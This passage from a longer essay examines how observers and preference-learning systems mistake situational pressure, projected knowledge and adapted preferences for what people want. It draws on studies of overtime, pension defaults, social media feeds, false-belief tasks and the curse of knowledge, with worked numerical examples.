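Walker and colleagues applied an equation to essays and donations in which the log-odds of an act are *s* + *d*. Here the act is accepting a request for overtime, and *d* is how much the worker likes or dislikes working overtime. The term *s* covers everything outside him that affects his answer, such as the manager's displeasure, the extra pay, or the lack of another job to go to.

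Suppose a worker dislikes overtime (d = −1) but the pressure to accept it is strong (s = 3). The sum is 2, so he accepts 88 per cent of requests. The designer of a scheduling system assumes the pressure is mild (s = 1). Under that assumption, only d = +1 predicts 88 per cent, so the system infers that he likes overtime as much as he actually dislikes it.

More data makes the system more confident in the wrong answer, as it did for the observer who overlooked the locked door. Suppose the system starts by giving *d* = −1 and *d* = +1 equal probability. With *s* fixed at 1, a man who disliked overtime would accept only half the requests. After he accepts seven of eight requests, the system puts the probability that he likes overtime at 93 per cent. After he accepts 22 of 25, it puts the probability at 99.97 per cent. The usual check on a learned model, whether it predicts new cases, does not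 reveal the error, because the wrong account predicts next month's answers exactly as well as the right one.

The two accounts make different predictions when the situation changes. If a union agreement removes the pressure (s = 0), the system predicts that he will accept 73 per cent of requests, but he accepts 27 per cent. By then the system may have been offering him extra shifts first because it had inferred that he wanted them.

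Behaviour in one fixed situation reveals only the sum of *s* and *d*, so the observer counts any part of *s* she leaves out as preference. The learner can't separate pressure from preference either, even though, unlike in the general impossibility result, it has an exact model of how the worker turns them into a choice.

A learner that copies human attributions would also copy people's estimates of *s*. If people allowed for only half of the pressure, roughly as the admissions staff did with lenient grading, they would infer d = +0.5 and still have the sign wrong. If they missed only a seventh of it, like the executives who rated airport managers, they would infer about −0.6 and predict 36 per cent acceptance, a tolerable error. Both fractions come from judgements of ability, so they are only a rough guide. In this example, the sign flips once the observer misses more than a third of the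 pressure.

### What breaks the tie

The obvious remedy is to watch the same person under different pressures. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed when this works for an actor who plans ahead. With ten states and four possible actions in each, a reward function has 40 numbers. The actor's policy gives only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. The remaining ten correspond to how good each state is for the actor's future, so an observer can't tell whether he enjoys what he is doing or puts up with it for what it leads to.

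Observing him in a second, sufficiently different environment removes this freedom and fixes the reward function up to a constant, but the proof by Cao and colleagues assumes that the observer knows how both environments work. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition she can use to check whether two environments differ enough.

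The overtime example shows why that matters. If a system correctly treats the pressure as 0 after the union agreement, it can infer d = −1 directly from the 27 per cent, then calculate that the pressure used to be 3. If it also assumes that the earlier pressure was only 1, it can't fit both periods. With equal data from each, its best fit is d ≈ −0.2, which would mean the man hardly cares either way, and it predicts 69 and 46 per cent instead of 88 and 27. Variation in pressure helps only if the observer judges the differences correctly, though here the poor fit should at least make her suspicious.

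Even a system that gets the differences in pressure right also needs to know the actual pressure in one situation. A situation with no pressure at all is the easiest to recognize. Suppose the busy season ends, the pressure falls from 3 to 1, and the worker now accepts half the requests. A system that correctly registers a fall of 2, but thinks the pressure went from 1 to −1, finds that d = +1 fits both seasons perfectly.

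The options a person had are another kind of evidence. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, a shopper buys the more expensive of two packets of peanuts because she notices only its flashy wrapping. A robot that assumes she compared both packets infers that she likes flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The researchers also gave simulated robots randomly wrong ideas of a person's options. The median loss was zero, since the error often left the robot's best course of action unchanged, but a few very bad cases made the average loss higher.

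The observer can also ask people what they prefer, but the situation also influences their answers. A worker whose manager asks whether he minds staying late is under much the same pressure as when he stayed. An anonymous question from someone with no power over him is more useful because the pressures on his answer differ from those on the act.

If none of these is possible, the learner can at least represent its uncertainty about *s*. If it assigns equal probability to pressures of 1 and 3, and to the worker liking or not liking overtime, it will stay at fifty-fifty on *d* no matter how many requests it observes at 88 per cent. This is more useful than false certainty because it shows the designer that the system needs a different kind of evidence.

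Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, use a similar equation, in which the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that if two features of the data always occur together, such as professional topics and a formal tone, no analysis can separate their effects. Another problem arises when people rate answers to their own questions. Medical experts ask about niche topics and also like technical detail, so a system that doesn't know who the experts are may learn that anyone who asks about a niche topic wants jargon.

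### Working hours, poverty and defaults

Economists infer what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. To apply it to working hours, some have had to separate *s* from *d*. In *Work Hours Mismatch*, Lachowska, Mas and colleagues (2024) analysed the hours that employers in Washington State reported for about 3.7 million workers between 2001 and 2014. They modelled the logarithm of a person's hours as the sum of an employer effect, a worker effect, and terms for the year and for chance. The employer and worker effects can't be separated using one job alone, but people change jobs, and someone who works long hours at every employer probably wants to.

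Differences between employers explained about 27 per cent of the variation in hours, and differences between workers explained only 7 per cent. Without a correction for the small number of jobs in which each person appears, the workers' share would have been estimated at about 45 per cent, because chance fluctuations in someone's hours can be mistaken for a lasting preference.

Job changes alone don't show whether people want more hours or fewer, since adding a constant to every employer effect and subtracting it from every worker effect leaves their sum unchanged. So the researchers also looked at where people moved voluntarily, assuming that a good employer attracts staff from other good employers and loses few. Employers with longer hours ranked higher even at the same wage. On average, people wanted more work than they had, and their actual hours differed from the best available hours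 by about 15 per cent. Hours were most constrained at low-wage employers and in shops, hotels and restaurants.

An observer who sees a shop assistant work 25 hours a week and concludes that she values her free time may therefore have it backwards. Poverty often works this way, by shortening the list of options. Taking the only job within reach shows that a person prefers it to no job, and little else. The same applies to people in jobs with unpredictable shifts. The economists Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais used real hiring at a call centre to measure what applicants would pay for better conditions, and many would give up some wages to keep a standard nine-to-five week, according to Equitable Growth's *Are employees willing to forgo pay for better work schedules?*

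A default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, is a gentler pressure and easier to overlook. Suppose one firm enrols its staff in a pension unless they opt out, and 95 per cent are members. At a similar firm staff have to sign up, and 50 per cent do. A learner trained only on data from the first firm would infer that staff overwhelmingly want to save. If the two defaults shift the log-odds of membership by equal amounts in opposite directions, averaging the two log-odds cancels the shifts, and the staff's own preference corresponds to about 81 per cent membership. This estimate assumes the shifts are equal, which the enrolment figures can't confirm.

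### Feeds built to hold attention

Social media companies rank posts largely by what they predict a user will engage with. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether someone would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. Treating this behaviour as preference leaves the feed's design out of *s*. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) notes that the length of a video affects how long people watch it, whether or not it interests them, and engineers have developed several ways to subtract this effect. *SwitchTube* (2026) had people use different versions of a video app. They started more videos in the version led by recommendations but spent less time there than in the one built around search. Which version they seem to prefer therefore depends on whether one counts videos started or minutes spent.

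The pressure can also come from other users. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, offered more than 1,000 American college students choices with real money at stake. Users wanted $55 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else kept it, and $47 to give up Instagram. The same users would have paid $24 (TikTok) or $6 (Instagram) to have everyone taking part at their university, themselves included, leave for four weeks, even though the usual reading of the first amounts is that they value both apps highly. Users who wished the platform gone most often gave fear of missing out as their reason for staying.

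*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, treats the price someone asks to quit while others stay as the sum of what the platform's existence is worth to her and the cost of being left out. For the average TikTok user, these are −$24 and $79, which add up to $55. An observer who infers from the $55 that she enjoys TikTok has mistaken the cost of being left out for enjoyment. Offering to remove everyone at once works because it eliminates most of that cost, much as the union agreement did for the overtime worker. A general dislike of technology companies doesn't explain the result, since students still put a positive value on the existence of map apps.

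The dollar figures are less reliable than the pattern. The offer covered only participating students, who put the chance that the mass Instagram deactivation would happen at about 45 per cent. Judging by their choices about money, 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would rather have the platform gone. But when the researchers asked them directly whether they would prefer a world without it, 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users said they would.

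Other studies find smaller gaps between what people say and what they do. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users whether they wanted to see more tweets like those in front of them. Half the tweets came from the engagement ranking, and half were the latest from accounts the users followed. Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they rated them 0.18 lower. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 news readers with their clicks. For 77 per cent, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. Yet the average overlap between stated and most-clicked categories was only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means the two lists are identical. People can apparently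 identify their main interest but are much worse at listing the rest.

Stated preferences are also an imperfect standard. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 young adults who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with poor sources, and who blamed the algorithm. They may be right, but people who are not proud of their clicks have a motive to blame the situation. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) adds that what someone wants to see in a feed may differ from the values she holds. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets in each user's feed by stated preference, the feed became less angry, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common.

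### Preferences that have adapted

So far pressure has only hidden a fixed *d*, but lasting pressure can also change it. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has come to want what is available because nothing else was. Suppose that after ten years of late shifts the overtime worker has lost touch with his friends, and his *d* has drifted from −1 to +0.5. When the union agreement arrives, he accepts 62 per cent of requests. A learner that judges every situation perfectly would correctly report that he now mildly likes overtime. Watching him in more situations wouldn't reveal that he once disliked it, because the pressure has already changed his preference.

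Whether a system should serve such a preference is a moral question. One objection is that serving it rewards whoever applied the pressure, since anyone who can keep a person at work long enough will eventually get his consent. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a similar worry about AI systems, which help to form the preferences they learn. If we test only whether a system satisfies the preferences people express, we can't distinguish a system that respects those preferences from one that has shaped them. Feeds may already shape preferences to some extent. Milli and colleagues point out that users tend to follow accounts the ranking has shown them, so over time even a feed of the latest tweets from followed accounts partly reflects the algorithm.

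However, every preference forms under some limits. A person who has built a good life within her limits may fairly resent an observer who treats her contentment as a symptom. It seems reasonable to ask whether she would keep the preference after learning how she formed it and living with a real alternative for a while. Finding out takes a conversation or a trial period, and a longer record of her behaviour can't replace either.

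### Discounting too much

A designer may overcorrect for this bias. A second worker enjoys overtime (d = +1) and has a manager who asks politely (s = 1), so he too accepts 88 per cent of requests. A system that assumes s = 3 infers d = −1 and starts to protect him from shifts he wants. He may find this error more insulting than the first, though the two are equally large.

If a system can assume any amount of pressure, no behaviour can refute its estimate of what a person wants. However often the second worker volunteers, the system can keep d = −1 by raising its estimate of *s*. A choice that the system attributes to very strong pressure, like the museum gift after the guide's plea, also provides little evidence of preference. The estimate therefore stays near the prior, which is the designer's assumption about what such people want. Poor people make more of their choices under pressure,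 so a system that discounts heavily for pressure gives the least weight to the choices of people with the fewest options.

The evidence on working hours and social media feeds contains warnings of this kind. In Washington State, a system that cut hours on the assumption that employers make people work longer than they would like would have hurt the average worker. A designer who dismissed all engagement on Twitter as compulsion would have discarded a ranking that users slightly preferred, except for political content. Judging by their choices about money, about 40 per cent of TikTok users did not want the platform gone.

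In some cases it isn't clear what belongs in *s*. Interviewed in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), the researcher Owain Evans describes someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a late invitation to a party. The party could be a temptation, and so part of the situation, or he could value living for the moment. His behaviour fits both explanations, and his friends might disagree about which is right.

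For overtime, at least, the employer can easily test this by giving both workers a private way to refuse without penalty, which brings *s* close to zero. Over the next ten requests, the man who likes overtime should accept about seven and the man who dislikes it about three.

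## Egocentric projection: giving others one's own knowledge and point of view

The overtime worker knew what he was agreeing to, but people often act on beliefs that are wrong or out of date. An observer who knows the truth may fail to notice this, and she is then liable to conclude that they wanted whatever they ended up with. One cause is egocentric projection, in which she assumes they knew what she knows.

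### The swapped cupboards

Suppose a kitchen has chocolate in the left cupboard and crackers in the right. While a woman is out, her flatmate swaps them. The flatmate thinks the woman is equally likely to want either. She comes home and opens the left cupboard. Someone who didn't know about the swap would do this 90 per cent of the time if they wanted chocolate and 10 per cent of the time, perhaps absent-mindedly, if they wanted crackers.

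If he keeps track of what she believes, he should now be 90 per cent sure that she wants chocolate. If he substitutes his own knowledge for her beliefs, he reasons as though she knew about the swap. A person who knew would open the left cupboard to get crackers, so he puts the probability of chocolate at only 10 per cent. His only error is in P(b | s), the probability he assigns to what she believes. His prior was fair, and he understands how desires lead to actions.

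He may also do something in between. Let L be the share of weight he gives to his own knowledge, and 1 − L the share he gives to hers. By his reckoning, someone who wants chocolate opens the left cupboard with probability 0.9(1 − L) + 0.1L, and someone who wants crackers opens it with probability 0.1(1 − L) + 0.9L. These add up to 1, so with equal priors Bayes' rule gives

P(chocolate | left cupboard) = 0.9 − 0.8L

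At L = 0.25, he is 70 per cent sure she wants chocolate. At L = 0.5, he learns nothing about what she wants, and above 0.5 he thinks she probably wants crackers.

L should equal the chance that the other person shares the observer's knowledge. If there is a one-in-five chance that she saw him make the swap, L should be 0.2, and 74 per cent is the correct answer. Projection is an error only to the extent that L exceeds that chance. In many projection experiments the other person is definitely ignorant, so there is a known right answer, which there was not in the essay experiments on correspondence bias.

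### Starting from one's own view

People give weight to their own knowledge even when they know that the other person lacks it. In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) proposed that an observer starts with how things look to her. If she has reason to think that the other person sees them differently, she adjusts her estimate in small steps and stops at the first one that could plausibly be his view. Usually a range of estimates would seem plausible, and she stops at the edge closest to her own view because she started there. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described this process, anchoring and adjustment, in 1974 as a general way of making estimates.

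In the first of five experiments, 70 students heard messages that a man named Tom had supposedly left on an answering machine. In one, he told a friend how hilarious a comedian was. The students had read either that Tom loved the show or that he hated it, so they knew whether he was being sincere or sarcastic, but the friend did not. Some students judged what Tom meant, on a scale from −1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic). Over twelve such messages, their answers averaged 0.61 when the event had gone badly and −0.52 when it had gone well. Other students predicted how the listener would take the message, and their answers averaged 0.34 and −0.27. The listener would hear the same words either way, so these two averages should have been equal. The students allowed somewhat for the listener's ignorance, but the gap between their predictions was still about 54 per cent as large as the gap between the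 first group's judgements.

If adjustment takes time, hurrying people should leave them closer to their own view. The researchers gave 48 students three seconds to decide whether the listener would hear sarcasm, and told another 48 to take their time. Hurried students expected the listener to hear sarcasm in 66 per cent of messages after a bad event and 28 per cent after a good one. For unhurried students, the figures were 50 and 45 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Hurried students also took longer to answer when they decided the listener would disagree with their own reading (1.01 seconds on average) than when they decided he would share it (0.82 seconds).

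Money had a similar effect in a taste test. Sixty-one students drank Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, and estimated how many people could tell them apart without being told. In an earlier test, only half had done so, no better than guessing. The students' estimates averaged 64.8 per cent, but fell to 54.4 per cent among those who could win a $50 gift certificate for the most accurate answer.

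These results show that effort reduces projection, but not that people stop at the first plausible answer. To test whether they do, the researchers asked some students what percentage of readers would think an ambiguous e-mail was sincere, and asked others for the lowest and highest plausible percentages. When the students knew that the writer was being sarcastic, the average estimate was 61 per cent and the plausible range was 59 to 73. When they knew that he was sincere, the estimate was 78 per cent and the range was 64 to 78. Both estimates were at or near the end of the range closest to the students' own reading. If the students had simply averaged their own view with the reader's, their estimates should have been nearer the middle. The comparison is elegant but rests on fewer than 20 students in each group.

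The remaining experiment used a pop song played backwards. Of the students told to listen for the phrase "It's fun to smoke marijuana", 88 per cent heard it, while nobody without the hint did. Yet the students with the hint guessed that about half of listeners without it would hear the phrase, while those who learned of the phrase only afterwards guessed about a fifth. The researchers also had students nod or shake their heads while answering, because they expected nodding to make people accept an early estimate. The results were in the expected direction, but neither of the two differences was reliable by itself.

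On this account, people don't always project. Projection was too small to detect among students who took their time over Tom's messages and among those who could win the gift certificate. Epley and colleagues also expect people to rely less on their own view when they already know the other person's view, as with close friends, or when their own view seems irrelevant. For example, a logger guessing what an environmentalist thinks may start from a stereotype instead. In political disputes, people tend to exaggerate how far the other side differs from them.

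### The curse of knowledge

Economic models often assume that a well-informed person can work out what a less-informed one thinks. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, tested this assumption with money at stake. They had 51 business students read reports on eight companies, written before the companies' 1980 earnings were known, and predict those earnings. Two months later, two groups of nine students read the same reports with the actual earnings filled in. These students then traded an asset that paid the 51 students' average prediction, so they should have ignored the actual earnings when pricing it.

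The researchers described the traders' estimates as a mixture:

estimate = w · actual earnings + (1 − w) · uninformed prediction

The weight w has the same role as L in the kitchen. At w = 0 the traders would have ignored what they knew, and at w = 1 they would have assumed that everyone knew it. In both markets, prices settled between these extremes.

One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, shows how this might happen. Its earnings per share rose from $3.37 in 1979 to $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned that an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would matter less the following year. A reader who already knows the 1980 figure may think this remark made the rise easy to predict, though to other readers it is only one remark among many. Knowing the outcome changes which evidence looks important, so an observer can project her knowledge even while trying to reason from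 what the other person read.

Another 31 students guessed the first group's predictions without seeing the actual earnings, and they showed no bias. Seeing the earnings therefore made the informed students' guesses less accurate, even though the earnings might seem a reasonable clue, since sensible readers should tend to predict roughly what happens.

Another 32 informed students made their estimates alone. They were paid for accuracy and were still biased, so payment does not always remove projection, though it did with the colas. Thirteen of them also learned the correct answer after each company, which made no detectable difference. This suggests that people who interpret others for a living may not learn to stop projecting, although eight companies are not much practice. Trading cut the bias roughly in half. One reason may be that the less biased traders bid and traded slightly more often,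 and so had more influence on prices.

### Where Vicki will look for her violin

Psychologists test whether young children understand false beliefs by telling them about a character who doesn't know that someone has moved her toy. Birch and Bloom (2007), in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, designed a harder version for adults. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container, then rearranges all the containers so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container.

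Participants who knew that the violin was in the red container put the chance that Vicki would look there at 34 per cent on average, compared with 23 per cent among those who knew only that Denise had moved it. They also gave the blue container, where Vicki had left the violin, 59 per cent instead of 71. Knowing that the violin was in a purple container, which stood somewhere else, made no detectable difference. Birch and Bloom concluded that adults project their knowledge when they can justify doing so, as they could here because the red container's position made it a plausible place for Vicki to look.

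Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) wanted to use the story to measure individual differences, but had trouble reproducing the effect. Their paper, *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, reports seven experiments with 3,074 people. Across all seven, participants who knew that the violin was in the red container gave that container about 26 per cent, against 21 per cent for those who did not. The effect was 0.20 standard deviations, less than half the original 0.47. The original experiment, with about 50 people in each group, would have had only a 17 per cent chance of detecting an effect this small. Bridgers and Frank tested 225 people online for *Replication of 'The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning about False Beliefs'* and found no reliable difference.

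Even the small remaining effect may not be projection. In one of the seven experiments, people who knew that the violin was in the purple container also rated the red one higher, at 31 per cent against 22. Projecting what they knew would not have raised their rating of the red container. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt suggest that keeping two versions of events in mind may interfere with people's answers.

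The replications show that adults are good at allowing for a false belief when they have time and a short story states what the character saw. That is no reason to dismiss the results with Tom's messages or the company reports, where participants had to work out for themselves how things would look to someone with less information.

### Objects the speaker cannot see

Someone who follows an instruction also has to infer a goal, because the words "the small candle" may fit several candles. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) placed a participant and a "director" on opposite sides of an upright grid of 16 slots. The director told the participant which objects to move. Covers hid some slots from the director but not from the participant. In one arrangement, the participant could see three candles, but the smallest was in a slot hidden from the director.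 When the director asked for "the small candle", he could only mean the smaller of the two he could see.

Participants often considered the hidden object first. Their median time to settle on the right object, measured with an eye tracker, was 0.7 seconds longer than when the hidden slot held something irrelevant. They reached for the hidden object in 23 per cent of trials and usually picked it up. Forgetting what the director could see does not explain this, because 40 new participants in a second experiment put the objects in the hidden slots themselves and still reached for the wrong one in 20 per cent of trials. Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, argued from a further version of the game that adults have a sophisticated theory of mind but do not reliably use it to interpret what others do.

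The directors in these experiments were assistants working from a script, and Hawkins and Goodman (2016), in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, attributed the results to the script. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, developed this objection into a theory. A director can see that some slots are covered, so she knows that the listener may see objects that she can't. A helpful director would therefore give more detail than she needs to tell apart the objects she can see, just as someone looking for her dog in a busy park would mention its blue collar. Listeners expect this extra detail, which saves them the effort of checking what the director can see.

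In this theory, people choose how much weight to give their partner's view by comparing the benefit with the mental effort. The benefit depends on how much work the partner is already doing. If, for example, a speaker's helpful descriptions left only one request in fifty ambiguous, a listener would gain little by checking the speaker's view every time. The best weight would then be somewhere between ignoring the partner's view and relying on it completely.

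Two experiments supported the theory. In the first, speakers described objects more fully when some slots were hidden from them, even though they could not know what was there. The second repeated the 2003 game and compared the old script with descriptions that directors worded themselves. The scripted descriptions were less informative than listeners would have expected, and listeners made fewer errors as they got used to the script. Listeners who just ignored the director's view would have had no reason to improve.

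This explains well why listeners don't always check, but choosing the hidden candle is still a mistake, because a director cannot ask for something she doesn't know is there, however carelessly she speaks. Saving effort is a sensible policy, but it produces errors when a partner does less than her share, and people notice this only after making some. Perspective itself also appears to be part of the difficulty. *Why are there limits on theory of mind use?* (2010) reports that adults made more errors when they interpreted instructions from an ignorant speaker's perspective than when they followed an arbitrary rule. Samuel (2020), however, questions whether errors that psychologists call egocentric need to involve another person's perspective.

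Other people's viewpoints can also interfere with one's own. Dana Samson and colleagues (2010) showed people a picture of a room with dots on the walls and a figure standing in it. People took longer to say how many dots they could see themselves when the figure could see fewer. The figure may only be directing their attention, without their working out what it sees, because an arrow in its place can cause a similar delay. Several eye-tracking experiments cited by Hawkins and colleagues challenge anchoring and adjustment more directly. Listeners in these experiments took account of the speaker's view from the first moments, when anchoring and adjustment predicts that they should be most egocentric. On a rival account, people consider both views at once, and models that weight the two about equally fit many of the results. The formula for the cupboards works with either account, because L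 describes only how much of the observer's own view remains in her answer.

### Thirst, cold and ownership

Observers project what they feel as well as what they know. In 2003, Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water. People were more likely to think that thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger if they had just exercised than if they were about to. An observer's thirst does not affect how lost hikers feel, so at least one of the two groups misjudged them.

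Van Boven and colleagues later divided such judgements into two steps. People first predict how they would react in the other person's situation, then adjust for differences between themselves and that person. Either step can go wrong. In the first step, a thirsty woman may overestimate how much thirst would bother her on a mountain next week, before she considers how the hikers differ from her.

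Projection of this kind seems to depend on whom people are judging. MindBlog's *we dont project our visceral states* (2012) describes two experiments in which people who were outdoors in winter overestimated how much the cold bothered others, and people who had eaten salty snacks without water overestimated others' thirst. Both effects disappeared when participants believed the others held opposing political views. This fits the suggestion that people don't use themselves as a starting point when judging someone they think of as very different. But a judgement that doesn't vary with the observer's thirst may still be wrong. Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Projection of visceral needs*, found that people projected thirst more when they had been unable to satisfy it.

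In the inference formula, a projected feeling mostly affects the prior, P(g), by making "she wants a drink" seem more probable before she has done anything. People can project their own goals in the same way, and act on them. Oettingen and colleagues (2014) give the example of someone who assumes that a stranger in a hallway is looking for the same doctor's office and offers the stranger a tip, which is kind if the assumption is right.

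Projection can also lead to correspondence bias. People value things more once they own them. Dunning, Van Boven and Loewenstein (2001), in *Egocentric empathy gaps in social interaction and exchange*, found that non-owners fail to allow for this and have difficulty learning to. Suppose a buyer thinks a mug is worth $3 and guesses that its owner will want $4, but the owner asks for $7. According to Epley and colleagues, the buyer believes she has already allowed for the owner's position, so she attributes the remaining $3 to his character and decides he is greedy.

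### How far projection moves the answer

The experiments measured different things, but most allow a rough estimate of L. The estimate is the distance from the correct answer to the average answer, divided by the distance from the correct answer to the one a person would give if she fully substituted her own view. For the shelf experiment, the table uses the share of trials in which participants reached for the hidden object. The last column applies each value to the cupboards.

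| Task | Rough value of L | Resulting probability of chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's messages, no instruction about pace | 0.54 | 47% |
| Tom's messages, three-second limit | at least 0.38 | at most 60% |
| Tom's messages, told to take their time | at least 0.05 | at most 86% |
| Colas, no prize | 0.30 | 66% |
| Colas, prize for accuracy | 0.09 | 83% |
| Hidden objects on the shelf | 0.23 | 72% |
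| Violin, original experiment | 0.14 | 79% |
| Violin, seven replications | 0.06 | 85% |

The cola figures depend on the assumption that students started out believing everyone can taste the difference. The figures for the students with a three-second limit and for the unhurried students are minimums, because nobody measured how sure these students were of their own reading.

In most of these cases, the flatmate would still think that the woman wants chocolate, but with less confidence than he should. Even a small loss of confidence can matter when the prior favours crackers. If she wanted chocolate on only one evening in five, an observer who tracked her belief would put chocolate at 69 per cent after seeing her open the left cupboard. With L at 0.14, the flatmate would put it at 48 per cent, so he would bring her crackers.

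An average can also hide complete failures. Participants at the shelf reached for the wrong candle in some trials and the right one in the rest. A machine that faithfully copied their behaviour would follow most instructions correctly and get a minority entirely wrong.

### Mistakes read as preferences

An observer who projects their own knowledge onto someone who is mistaken will conclude that the person wanted the result of the mistake. The flatmate who assumes that the woman knew about the swap sees her find crackers and thinks she wanted them. If he acts on this, he will help her repeat the mistake, perhaps by moving the crackers somewhere easier to reach.

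In the kitchen, she sees the crackers, closes the door and opens the other cupboard. An observer who keeps watching soon has much better evidence of what she wants, because by then she knows what the observer knows. A learner loses that evidence if it records only the first door, or if it counts clicks without recording whether people immediately go back.

Many false beliefs go uncorrected for a long time. On cold mornings, a man sets his thermostat to 30 degrees because he believes the room will warm up faster. With most heating systems it won't, since the thermostat only determines when the heating stops. But the room does get warm, so he has no reason to give up his belief. An observer who knows how the thermostat works, and assumes the man does too, will infer that he likes a room at 30 degrees. If the man turns the dial down when the room reaches 20 degrees, he reveals what he wanted,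 but if he leaves for work before then, the record will contain only repeated requests for 30.

Repeated observations don't solve the problem while the false belief lasts. Suppose the woman makes the same choice several times and never learns of the swap. An observer who completely substitutes his own knowledge for hers puts the probability that she wants chocolate at 10 per cent after the first choice, 1.2 per cent after the second and 0.1 per cent after the third. If he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she knows what he knows (L = 0.3), his estimate starts at 66 per cent, rises to almost 70 and stays there. The more often she repeats the choice, the closer his estimate comes to 1 − L, because her choices fit "she wants chocolate and doesn't know" exactly as well as "she wants crackers and does". Repetition would help only if he treated whether she knows as independent from one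 choice to the next, and even then only if L were below a half.

Camerer and colleagues connect the curse of knowledge with hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an event was more predictable than it was. They expect employers to punish sound decisions that turned out badly, because the outcome seems obvious afterwards. A value learner would make a similar mistake if its records included a fund's collapse and it assumed that investors could see this coming. It would conclude that they enjoy risk or don't care about money. Removing later events from the records would help, but a system that learned about the collapse elsewhere would still have to ignore it when inferring what the investors wanted.

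### When the observer knows more

Projection does no harm when the observer and the actor know the same things. If nobody had swapped the contents of the cupboards, the flatmate could have substituted his beliefs for hers and still answered 90 per cent. Projection is therefore usually a sensible shortcut among people who live in the same place and have read the same news. In *Children Are Cursed*, an earlier experiment, three- to five-year-olds misjudged what another person knew only when they themselves knew more. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021) suggest that false-belief tests may partly measure how well people overcome this bias.

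The mixture that Camerer and colleagues used for the traders shows how the error grows. Rearranged, it says that

error in the estimate = w · (what the observer expects − what the actor expects)

For a fixed w, the error is proportional to the gap between the observer's belief and the other person's. Suppose a patient agrees to a painful treatment because she thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of working. A doctor who puts the chance at 40 per cent, and whose w is 0.3, will think the patient expects 68 per cent. A specialist who knows the chance is 5 per cent, and projects to the same degree, will think she expects 57.5 per cent. The specialist is better informed about the treatment but makes the larger error about what the patient believes. The specialist will also overestimate how much pain the patient would accept for a smaller chance, and may offer her treatments she would refuse if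 she understood the odds.

A larger gap usually also includes more separate facts. The kitchen example involved one fact, but someone choosing a pension relies on beliefs about inflation, fees, tax and how long she will live. Suppose her choice depends on ten beliefs, and an adviser replaces each with his own 6 per cent of the time, the rate from the violin replications. If these errors are independent, he will get at least one belief wrong 46 per cent of the time.

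A machine that knows far more than its users is in the specialist's position. What it would inherit from people depends on what it copies. If it only reproduces human raters' answers, it inherits errors that reflect the gap in knowledge between the raters and the people they judged, which is often small. But a general-purpose system has to interpret people in cases no rater has seen. If it has learned the human procedure of starting from what one knows and allowing a little for others' ignorance, it will start from what the machine knows. The same L then applies to a much larger gap, so a procedure that caused only small errors among the raters causes serious ones in the machine. This follows from the model and is not an experimental result. Language models would have to be tested to find out whether they behave this way.

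There is reason to expect a machine to do better than this. People project more when they are hurried or unmotivated, and a machine can spend more computation on the problem. The difference between a machine and a person may also be easier to notice because it is so large, just as people stop using themselves as a starting point when they judge a political opponent. However, the division of labour that protects human listeners may fail. A speaker who sees a covered slot knows that she should say more, but someone typing a request usually cannot tell what the machine knows that she doesn't.

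A designer could also overcorrect. If the woman did see the swap, she opened the left cupboard because she wanted crackers, and a machine that assumes she didn't see it will bring her chocolate. A system that treats every surprising choice as a mistake will override people who know what they are doing, including those who know something the machine doesn't.

The flatmate can find out what she wants more easily by telling her that he has moved the chocolate and seeing which door she opens. Before acting on a user's request, a machine can often do the same by mentioning the one fact that might change her mind, but it has to suspect that she doesn't know it. As Camerer and colleagues point out, the curse of knowledge makes experts see less need to share what they know, so the observers who project most are the least likely to mention it.

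## False consensus: taking one's own preferences as the norm

False consensus distorts an observer's prior about what people in general want, so it can mislead her before she has seen anyone act. People who prefer brown bread, for example, tend to give a higher estimate of how many others prefer it than people who prefer white bread do.

People show false consensus when they think their own preference is more common than people without that preference think it is. They don't have to believe that most people share it. A man who walks tightropes between skyscrapers knows that few others would, but he still shows false consensus if he thinks the hobby is more common than the rest of us do.

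### Four stories and a sandwich board

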